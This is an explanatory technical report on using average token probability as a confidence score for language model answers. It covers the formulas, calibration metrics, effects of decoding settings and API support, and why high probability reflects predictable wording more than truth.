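# Average token probability as a confidence score for language model responses

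## How the score is computed and how a confidence score is judged

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. Average token probability is the mean of these probabilities over a whole response, a number between 0 and 1. Developers and researchers often read it as the model's confidence in its answer. For instance, a company might let software act on every answer that scores above some threshold and send the rest to a person.

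Confidence scores are needed because language models sometimes hallucinate, writing text that is false or that their source material does not support, but so fluent that the error is hard to notice. Most ways of catching these errors run the model again, either to grade its own answer or to produce several answers for comparison. Token probabilities require no extra runs, because the model already computes them while generating the response. They also lie between 0 and 1, which makes them natural candidates for a confidence score, as Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) note in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*. However, they are probabilities of text, and *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) states that no quantity a model produces during generation is the probability that the answer as a whole is correct.

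### How a language model writes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define a language model as a machine learning model that predicts upcoming words, which it does by assigning a probability to each possible next one. To write one token, a modern model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. *ConfTuner* (2025), like most of the literature, calls this score a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

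$$p_k = \frac{\exp(f_k)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j)}$$

Here $f_k$ is the logit of candidate token $k$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model has written "The capital of Australia is" and its vocabulary holds only three tokens: "Sydney" with a logit of 3.0, "Canberra" with 2.9 and "Melbourne" with 1.8. The exponentials of these logits are 20.1, 18.2 and 6.0, which sum to 44.3. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the arithmetic is the same.

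The model then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable candidate, here "Sydney"; other settings draw a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the model uses the chosen token as input for the next step and repeats the process until the response ends (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*).

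Every token probability is conditional on the prompt and all the earlier tokens, including any mistakes. If the model wrongly writes "Sydney", the full stop after it can still have a very high probability. Shorinwa and colleagues warn that the first wrong token may have a low probability while all the tokens after it have high ones.

### Five numbers from one list of probabilities

A response with $n$ tokens has token probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$. Their product is the sequence probability, which is the model's probability for that exact string. The product is exact by the chain rule of probability, because each $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the tokens before it.

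Products of this kind get small quickly. Jurafsky and Martin work through a toy model built from queries to a restaurant database, one that predicts each word from the word before it. The sentence "I want English food" comes out at 0.000031, although there is nothing odd about it. Longer text fares worse, simply because each further factor is at most 1. This is why many researchers divide out the length, as *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) explains; without that step, longer responses tend to get lower confidence. (Whether the division helps or harms is a separate dispute.)

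In this report, the length-normalised likelihood is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the $n$-th root of their product. Taking the root adjusts for the length of the response. Software computes this mean by averaging the log-probabilities and exponentiating the result, because a product of hundreds of small numbers can fall below the smallest positive value a computer can store. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the length-normalised likelihood.

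Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The capital is Canberra, so the sentence is false. The token probabilities, again invented, are 0.98 for "The", 0.99 each for "capital", "of", "Australia" and "is", 0.45 for "Sydney", and 0.97 for the full stop.

| Score | Formula | Value for the Sydney sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.91 |
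| Length-normalised likelihood | $\left(\prod_i p_i\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i\right)$ | 0.88 |
| Perplexity | $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p_i\right)$ | 1.14 |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_i p_i$ | 0.41 |
| Minimum token probability | $\min_i p_i$ | 0.45 |

The seven token probabilities add up to 6.36, and dividing by seven gives an average token probability of 0.91. For the length-normalised likelihood, the natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to −0.889, of which −0.799 comes from "Sydney". Dividing this total by seven gives −0.127, and exponentiating gives 0.88.

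A fair die with $k$ sides has a perplexity of $k$, so the perplexity of 1.14 means that the model wrote this sentence as if it were choosing among 1.14 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity adds no information to the length-normalised likelihood. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) points out that the response with the lowest perplexity always has the highest mean log-probability, so both measures pick the same response as the most certain.

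The minimum token probability scores a response by its least probable token alone. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the intuition that one low-confidence token may be enough to make a response unreliable. In the Sydney sentence, the least probable token happens to be the false one.

None of the five values is the chance that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The sequence probability of 0.41 is the probability of a single wording, and the model could have made the same false claim in many others.

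### Two different means, one name

The word "average" needs care, because papers and tools use it for both means and for some other things besides.

"Average" refers to different formulas in different papers, so the "average" for the Sydney sentence could be 0.91, 0.88, 0.13 or 0.10. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Reliability of Large Language Models by Leveraging Uncertainty-Aware In-Context Learning*, use the word for the arithmetic mean, but then take its negative logarithm. Ma and colleagues call the arithmetic mean "average" and the geometric mean "joint". In *I-CALM* (2026), the score has the subscript "avg" but is a geometric mean. Alves and Vermeersch also compute the geometric mean, though they refer to the average token log-probability. Shorinwa and colleagues use "average" for the negative of the mean log-probability, which rises as confidence falls.

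The arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, because the logarithm falls more steeply as a probability approaches zero. A probability below the average lowers the mean of the logarithms by more than one equally far above the average raises it. The two means are equal only when all the token probabilities are equal, and the gap between them grows as the probabilities spread out. For two tokens with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.51 and the geometric mean is 0.10.

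The arithmetic and geometric means of the token probabilities can also rank two responses differently. For example, if one response has token probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.10, and another has 0.65 for all three tokens, the first has the higher arithmetic mean (0.69 to 0.65) but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.65 to 0.46). Perplexity and the length-normalised likelihood are interchangeable for ranking, but the arithmetic mean can't replace either.

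*Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) uses the geometric mean because the probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, not their sum. The paper also reports that the geometric mean was consistently better calibrated in its experiments because it is less sensitive to large token probabilities. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, however, the arithmetic mean had lower calibration error for some models and datasets, and the geometric mean for others.

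The score also depends on which tokens are counted. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) averages over only the answer's tokens, while Ma and colleagues compute each mean twice, once over the final answer and once over the full response, including its reasoning. In the example above, both means are 0.45 if only the token "Sydney" counts as the answer. A reported average token probability is hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used and which tokens were counted.

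### Where the average came from

The geometric mean of token probabilities is much older than today's language models, and it was first used to measure something other than confidence. Jelinek describes speech recognition as finding the word string that maximises the probability of the sound given the words, multiplied by the probability of the words themselves. The language model supplies the second probability by multiplying the conditional probabilities of each word given the words before it.

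In 1977 Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker proposed perplexity as a measure of how hard a speech recognition task is, because vocabulary size was a poor guide. Two of the tasks they listed had vocabularies of 1,000 and 1,011 words but word perplexities of 21.11 and 6.41. In the second task, the context narrowed the options to the equivalent of about six words at each point. They acknowledged from the start that perplexity also had weaknesses.

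Perplexity later became the standard way to compare language models without building an application around them. Jurafsky and Martin describe setting aside some text that the models have not seen and preferring the model that gives it the higher probability.

According to *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025), the step towards confidence scores came in machine translation, when Blatz and colleagues (2004) extended perplexity to uncertainty about single tokens of a translation. More recent work on large language models adopted geometric averaging to reduce the effect of length.

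A model's perplexity on held-out text measures how well the model predicts what people wrote. When perplexity came to be used as a confidence score, the formula stayed much the same but was applied to text the model wrote itself. The user hopes that predictable text is also true. The definition doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested against answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

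### How to judge a confidence score

A confidence score can rank responses, so that right answers tend to score above wrong ones. This is enough for a reviewer who has time to check only the lowest-scoring tenth of the responses. A score can also estimate the chance that a response is right, which someone needs to weigh the harm of an error against the effort of a check. Ma and colleagues similarly distinguish estimating confidence, which means constructing a score, from calibrating it, which means adjusting the score to match how often answers are right.

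A score can do either job well and fail at the other. The table below shows five invented responses, two of them correct, each with three invented scores.

| Response | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | yes | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 3 | no | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 4 | no | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | no | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
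| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Two correct and three incorrect responses make six pairs. Score A ranks the correct response higher in all six, so its AUROC is 1. Score C does so in five but reverses responses 2 and 3, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Score B ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

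A score that measures uncertainty, such as perplexity, has to be reversed before computing AUROC, or a good AUROC of 0.8 will show up as 0.2. This mistake is easy to make. Yang and colleagues, whose scores measure uncertainty, word their definition of AUROC the wrong way round.

Alves and Vermeersch had a small open model answer questions, nearly all about a given passage, and wrap each short answer in a fixed format with a longer explanation. The geometric mean of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.80 when computed over the short answer alone, and 0.64 when computed over the whole output, four-fifths of which was formatting and explanation.

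AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, so two methods with the same AUROC can still perform differently on the highest-scored answers. In the same experiment, two classifiers given only the text of the question and answer both had an AUROC of 0.80. With the threshold set so that 95% of accepted answers were right, one accepted 22.7% of all answers and the other 9.0%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the other job. A score is calibrated if, among the responses it puts at 0.8, 80% are right. Since few responses share exactly the same score, one sorts them into bins of similar scores and compares the mean score in each bin with the share of correct responses there:

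$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of responses, $B_m$ is the set of responses in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ is the fraction of responses in a bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}$ is their mean score. The table uses two bins, split at 0.5. All of score A's values fall in the upper bin, where the mean score is 0.94 and the accuracy is 0.40, a gap of 0.54. Score A ranks the responses perfectly, but anyone who read its values as probabilities of being correct would expect almost every answer to be right when most are wrong.

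ECE depends on the choice of bins, especially when there are few responses. The ECE of score C rises from 0.07 with two equal bins to 0.33 with ten, because each response is then in its own bin.

Score B gives every response the overall accuracy, 0.40, so its ECE is zero, but it can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Something close to this happens in practice. When Alves and Vermeersch asked their model for the probability that its own answer was correct, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.07, better than the 0.11 of the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, but an AUROC of only 0.57. No threshold on the stated probabilities selected a group of answers that was 90% right.

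The Brier score mixes the two jobs. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct response counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}(c_r - o_r)^2$$

with $c_r$ for the score of response $r$ and $o_r$ for its outcome. Score C, which is the best of the three on neither AUROC nor ECE, has the best Brier score. A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, which Alves and Vermeersch apply, explains why. Apart from small differences within bins, the Brier score equals a calibration error, minus a term called resolution, plus a constant that depends only on the overall accuracy. Resolution grows as the accuracy in the separate bins moves away from the overall accuracy. For the five responses the constant is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Score B has no calibration error and no resolution, so it stays at 0.24. Score C has a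 little calibration error and much more resolution, and ends up lower.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. With enough marked answers, one can fit a rule that maps each raw score to the share of correct answers observed at that level. For the five responses above, a rule that turns every score A above 0.95 into 1 and every lower one into 0 would remove the calibration error, but five answers are far too few to trust the rule on new ones. A rule that only stretches or squeezes the scale keeps the responses in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC. Such a rule can't help score B either, because score B doesn't put the responses in any order.

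## How decoding settings and software change the number

A threshold or calibration rule carries over to new responses only if their scores are produced the same way as the old ones. Changing the decoding settings or software can break this even if the model stays the same. For example, the same token can get a different probability depending on when the software records it.

### Temperature, penalties and filters

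Before picking a token, software usually adjusts the logits. The most common adjustment is temperature, which divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(f_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j/T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

On the right-hand side, $p_k$ is the probability at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the formula squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A split of 0.7 and 0.3 becomes 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature of 2, the same split becomes 0.60 and 0.40.

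Penalties discourage repetition. A presence penalty, for instance, subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token already in the response. Filters remove unlikely candidates. Top-k keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.

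The table below makes each adjustment separately to the invented logits from the Australia example.

| Adjustment | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "Melbourne" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Top-k with $k = 2$ | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Presence penalty of 0.5 on "Sydney" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With the presence penalty, greedy decoding would write "Canberra", the right answer, but only because "Sydney" had already come up.

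### Raw and processed values

Software can record a token's probability before or after these adjustments. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, now records it before them by default. At each step, it computes log-probabilities from the unadjusted logits and saves them. It then removes forbidden tokens, applies penalties, divides by the temperature, filters the candidates and picks a token. Then it looks up the saved value for that token. It would record a probability of 0.45 for "Sydney" under all five settings in the table.

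Users can switch vLLM to "processed" values, which include all the adjustments. According to a comment in vLLM's source code, its previous engine used the logits after penalties and temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a company would have seen 0.52 for "Sydney" with the old engine and 0.45 with the new one, so a threshold of 0.5 would have started to reject the same token from the same model.

Processed values also change abruptly when the temperature reaches 0. At a temperature of 0.01, the program writes "Sydney" practically every time, and the token's processed value is 0.99995. At 0, vLLM uses greedy decoding and skips dividing by the temperature, so "Sydney" gets 0.45.

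It is harder to tell whether commercial interfaces record probabilities before or after applying the temperature. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) sets the temperature to 0 in its examples, yet the top two candidates to follow "My least favorite TV" have probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44. Dividing the logits by a temperature near 0 would have pushed these values close to 1 and 0, so the interface didn't do that. But it may treat 0 as a special case, as vLLM does. If an interface accepts a temperature setting, a developer can test it by sending the same prompt at two temperatures above 0 and comparing the logged probabilities of the same first token.

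Raw token probabilities are a better basis for a confidence score than processed ones, which partly depend on the decoding settings. For example, with top-k set to 1, every generated token has a processed probability of 1.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Even raw values depend on the decoding settings, which affect which token the model writes. Suppose the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Greedy decoding always picks the first, so the logged value is 0.6. Sampling at a temperature of 1 gives 0.6 for 60% of picks and 0.4 for the rest, for an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 picks the first candidate about 69% of the time, so the average is 0.54 for raw values and 0.57 for processed ones. The model's own distribution is the same in all these cases.

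Switching from greedy decoding to sampling barely changes the score of a response made up of near-certain tokens, but lowers the score of one with many open choices. When there are two candidate tokens and the more probable one has probability $p$, the logged probability is $p$ under greedy decoding and $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ on average under sampling at a temperature of 1. The difference, $(2p-1)(1-p)$, is largest at $p = 0.75$, where the logged probability is 0.75 under greedy decoding and averages 0.625 under sampling. At $p = 0.99$, the difference is less than 0.01.

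Averages from different decoding settings can't share a threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, a long response full of 0.6/0.4 choices would pass under greedy decoding and usually fail under sampling. Subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't help, because the gap depends on the distribution at each position. Sampled text also soon departs from the greedy text, after which the model computes probabilities for different sentences, which may be right or wrong in different places. It is safest to set the threshold using marked answers produced with the settings that will be in use. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper instead applies one threshold to attempts at several temperatures.

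### Tokens that the format forces

Many applications need output in a fixed format, such as JSON, a notation for structured data. Software can guarantee the format by masking, or blocking, every token that would break it. In a version of vLLM for Amazon's AI chips, AWS applies such a mask before the chip samples each token.

If the format allows only one token at some position, such as an opening bracket, that token's probability after masking is 1. Before masking, it might have been 0.02 if the model would otherwise have begun with "The". If a four-token answer with an average of 0.50 is surrounded by 16 forced tokens, the whole output averages 0.90 with the values after masking, but could average less than 0.50 with the values before masking. Both shifts are unrelated to the answer, so it makes sense to leave forced tokens out of the average. This fits Alves and Vermeersch's finding that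 their score separated right from wrong answers much better over the short answer alone than over the whole output.

Masking also affects tokens that do carry the answer. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a tutorial on Google's developer blog, Dong (2025) restricts the output to "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral" and gives the model the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." In the sample output, "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 0.98. This high value may only mean that "Neutral" was the best of the three labels, since the model could not answer that the sentence was mixed or unclear.

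When the output format isn't forced, uncertainty about the format can lower the average token probability. In OpenAI's example above, 0.56 is the probability of "show" and 0.44 is the probability of "My", which would start the sentence again. Nearly all the uncertainty was therefore about whether to continue the sentence or repeat it, rather than about which word should follow "TV".

### End-of-text tokens and split names

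A model ends its response by producing a special end-of-text token, which has its own probability. The product of the token probabilities is the probability of the complete response only if it includes the probability of this token. Without it, the product is the probability that a response begins with that text.

Counting the end-of-text token changes the average most when the answer is short. If the model answers only "Canberra", with a probability of 0.41, and then stops with a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.41 without the end-of-text token and 0.70 with it. In a response of several hundred tokens, the difference is negligible. A response cut off by a length limit has no end-of-text token to count.

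The way a model's vocabulary divides words has a similar effect. Together AI's *Log probabilities*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, shows a response that starts with "New" at a probability of 0.67, followed by " York" at 0.999998. The second token is almost certain once the model has written "New" in an answer about New York. The name averages 0.84 over its two tokens. If the vocabulary had a single token for "New York" with the same total probability, the average would be 0.67. If it split the name into four tokens and the last three were almost certain, the average would be 0.92.

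The geometric mean rises in much the same way, to 0.82 for two pieces and 0.91 for four, while the sequence probability stays at 0.67. Dividing by the length raises the score with each extra piece, although only the first piece was uncertain. Tokenizers tend to split rare names into more pieces than common ones, so a rare name can have a higher average than a common one whose first piece was equally uncertain.

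Even a single character can take more than one token. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model wrote a blue heart emoji as two tokens, the first with a probability of 0.91 and the second with one that rounds to 1. The same word can also have several alternative tokens, such as one with a leading space and one without. In OpenAI's autocomplete example, "because" appears twice among the top candidates, at 0.966 and 0.0065. The logged value covers only the version the model wrote, so here it slightly understates the word's total probability.

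Models have different vocabularies, so the same sentence can contain more easily predicted tokens for one model than for another. This is one reason to heed Together AI's warning that a confidence of 0.7 from one model isn't the same as 0.7 from another.

### Errors that make their continuation probable

Tokens that follow a mistake can still be highly probable, like the full stop after "Sydney", and a long continuation can outweigh the mistake's low probability. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, writes "Sydney" with a probability of 0.45 and stops, so the average is 0.45. If it instead continues with nine more tokens about the harbour and the opera house, each with a probability of 0.95, the average rises to 0.90 even though the answer is still wrong.

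The later tokens are probable because they fit Sydney well. If the model had started with "Canberra" and gone on about parliament, the later tokens could have been just as probable. Their probabilities therefore can't help distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but they make up nine-tenths of the average in this example. Together AI advises against relying on token probabilities deep in a long output, which it describes as noisier than those of the first few tokens.

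### What commercial interfaces return

OpenAI and Google have both recommended averages of this kind to developers, but as of late 2026 their newer models often don't return the token probabilities needed to compute them.

*Using logprobs*, which OpenAI has since archived, describes the average log-probability per token as a common way "to choose the best generation". It also suggests perplexity as a measure of confidence in a result, but warns that high confidence doesn't guarantee accuracy. In its example, a response on whether AI had grown in the past decade has a perplexity of 1.16, and one on the future of AI has a perplexity of 1.23. Two responses can't show whether perplexity tracks accuracy, and the second is an opinion, so it can't be scored as right or wrong.

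For current models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the token probability and temperature parameters unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so developers can't get token probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but a model may answer differently with reasoning off, so the score doesn't necessarily apply to the answer it would have reached by reasoning.

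Access to log-probabilities was also inconsistent for earlier models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned a log-probability for each output token, but that asking for two or more candidates at each position caused server errors in all the models tested except GPT-5.1. Another developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of log-probabilities was empty whenever a request enforced a JSON format.

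Google goes furthest in building the average into its interface. The response format in Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse* has an avgLogprobs field for the average log-probability of the response's tokens, which is the logarithm of the length-normalised likelihood. According to the documentation, the field can be used to compare the quality of responses of different lengths, and a higher value suggests "a more confident and coherent response", while a low log-probability for a token can indicate a hallucination.

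Dong likewise suggests using the average as a "grounding" or "confidence" score for answers that draw on retrieved documents. In a test on an invented knowledge base, the average was higher when the system had retrieved the right text than when it had retrieved poorly or not at all. The test covered only these three scenarios and concerned whether the text supported the answer, so it doesn't show that the average would catch an answer that faithfully repeats a false document.

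Google's documentation still lists the field, but newer Gemini models may not fill it. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the two models returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply stated that this was intended and that "3.X models" no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user describes the feature working on preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 and then failing from one day to the next. LossFunctionary found in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API has no setting for token probabilities either.

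Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models. The layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty. It raises no error, so a program that relies on the score has to check for missing values itself. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards also reject any temperature below 1, so developers can't ask them for greedy decoding.

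Open models are the main alternative. Together AI returns token probabilities for models it hosts and suggests using them on short classification tasks, such as labeling emails. A cheap model labels the email, and if the probability of the label's first token is below 0.85, a stronger model relabels it. Together AI advises against using token probabilities to judge open-ended text. Developers who run an open model themselves with vLLM can also choose whether to log token probabilities before or after the decoding settings are applied.

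## Why a high average signals predictable wording more than truth

Even with careful logging, the average measures how likely particular tokens were to come next, not how likely the resulting sentence is to be true.

Predictable wording and truth nearly coincide when the response is a single token that answers a familiar question in a fixed form. Suppose a prompt asks only for the chemical symbol for gold. There is only one sensible way to write the right answer, and nearly every text that gives the symbol gets it right. Any probability the model doesn't give "Au" goes mostly to other symbols, so uncertainty about the wording is also uncertainty about the fact.

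A false statement can have a high average token probability if people often write it. Many texts repeat that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, so a model that predicts text well should give the end of that sentence a high probability. Stock phrases such as "I hope this helps" are equally predictable and count towards the average, though they make no claim. Copying can also raise the average. If a user pastes in a report with a wrong sales figure and asks for a summary, the model may repeat the figure with a probability close to 1 because it is in the prompt.

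### One answer, many phrasings

A model that puts nearly all its probability on the right answer still divides it among the ways of writing that answer. In the invented example below, a model asked for the capital of France gives a total probability of 0.90 to three phrasings of "Paris" and 0.10 to wrong answers. The first token determines the phrasing, and each later token has a probability that rounds to 1.

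| Response | Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.30, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.20, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The model gives the claim a probability of 0.90, but no single response looks certain. Average token probability ranks the three responses in the opposite order from sequence probability. The least probable phrasing has the highest average because more near-certain tokens follow the choice of wording. A threshold of 0.75 would accept two of the responses and reject the third, even though all three make the same claim.

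*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

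One remedy is to divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt, such as the word "because". An answer then scores well if the question makes it more probable than the neutral prompt does. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method reached 58.0% accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, compared with 33.2% for sequence probability and 43.8% for mean log-probability.

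The mean log-probability scored 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, against 53.5% for the adjusted score. Holtzman and colleagues explain that an older language model wrote the wrong options, and that many of these are on topic but oddly put together. The average did best, then, on a test where natural wording was often enough to identify the right answer.

One test question is why a bar closed, and the right answer is that it was 3 AM. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, which makes the second about 55 times less probable, though it is just as good an explanation. Scoring the words "the bar closed" after each explanation instead keeps the scored wording the same, and the log-probability was then about −12 in both cases.

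These were base models. A later paper, *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), reports that getting a model to put more probability on the listed options doesn't always make it more accurate, so competing phrasings can't be the only reason that wrong answers win. It measures the competition as the total probability of all phrasings of an answer minus the probability of the listed phrasing. For "Paris" in the table, that is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The competition can't change which option wins if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

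When an open-ended response could be worded in several ways, the model divides probability among those wordings. A correct explanation with many good wordings can therefore have a lower average token probability than a wrong one written in standard phrases.

### Grammar and plausibility

Linguists have measured what string probability tracks by comparing sentences that differ in one respect. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a sentence's probability depends on how likely people are to express its message and whether the sentence is grammatical. The message can outweigh the grammar, as when GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", perhaps because people seldom write about several moons.

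Hu and colleagues tested the idea on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. On English pairs that differ only in a small grammatical error, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the correct sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. The researchers then pooled the sentences and scored each one alone. None of the five formulas they tried separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC above 0.75, although the mean log-probability was one of the two best. A confidence threshold has the same problem as the pooled test because it compares responses about unrelated things, and some responses are easier to predict whatever their quality.

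Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, ran a similar experiment on how plausible the events described in sentences are. They used the base and post-trained versions of three open 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT). The table shows how often the six models gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability, and how often people rated it higher.

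| Plausible sentence | Implausible sentence | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher bought the laptop. | The laptop bought the teacher. | 93–97% | 100% |
| The actor won the award. | The actor won the battle. | 91–93% | 99% |
| The nanny tutored the boy. | The boy tutored the nanny. | 71–82% | 95% |

The models were good at detecting impossible events and weaker at detecting merely unlikely ones. Post-training usually made little difference. The largest drop, from 82% to 73%, was for Mistral on sentences like the one about the nanny.

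This is real knowledge about the world, but it concerns kinds of events rather than particular ones. "The actor won the award" is a plausible sentence even about an actor who lost. Sydney is also a plausible capital of Australia because it is the country's largest city. False answers like these are grammatical and describe something that could easily have been true, and the experiments give no reason to expect low scores for them.

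In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues looked at what happens after an odd word. The sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" makes sense if the previous sentence explains that Anna dressed up as a canary, but not if it only mentions that she was a cute child. The models gave the odd word itself, here "beak", a higher probability after the explanation in 90–99% of cases, but gave the whole sentence a higher probability in only 76–84%. They adjusted quickly after the odd word, and sometimes gave the later words a higher probability without the explanation than with it. Kauf and colleagues added up log-probabilities, but averaging them would give the same result because the scored sentence is the same in both cases.

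### When the most probable text is bad text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports that in open-ended writing, such as stories, decoding methods that search for highly probable text produce bland, incoherent or endlessly repetitive output. If probability tracked quality reliably, the most probable text should be among the best.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how loops affect average token probability, using the same arithmetic mean as here. They took 1,000 sentences from books, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random words, repeated each one 100 times, and fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters. The average token probability of the sentence rose with each repetition until it levelled off. After one repetition, more than 90% of the tokens were already more probable than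 they were the first time. This happened even with the random words.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns to copy as a shortcut. Once "I love oranges" has appeared, the words "I love" are a strong cue for "oranges". *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) traces the model's repetition to its training text, and reports a strong correlation across five datasets between repetition in that text and in the model's output.

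Repetition can raise a response's average token probability without adding information. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens with an average probability of 0.60, then repeats itself for 180 tokens with an average of 0.98. The average for the whole response is 0.94.

Newer models can still get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and all of them looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model, looped in 30% of its responses under greedy decoding, while its teacher model hardly looped.

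The most extreme case comes from machine translation, where the most probable output was often an empty translation, consisting of the end-of-text token alone. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation and ran it on 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. The empty translation was the most probable one for 51.8% of them. A larger model still ranked it first for 25.8%. Ordinary decoding avoided the problem only because it failed to find the most probable output.

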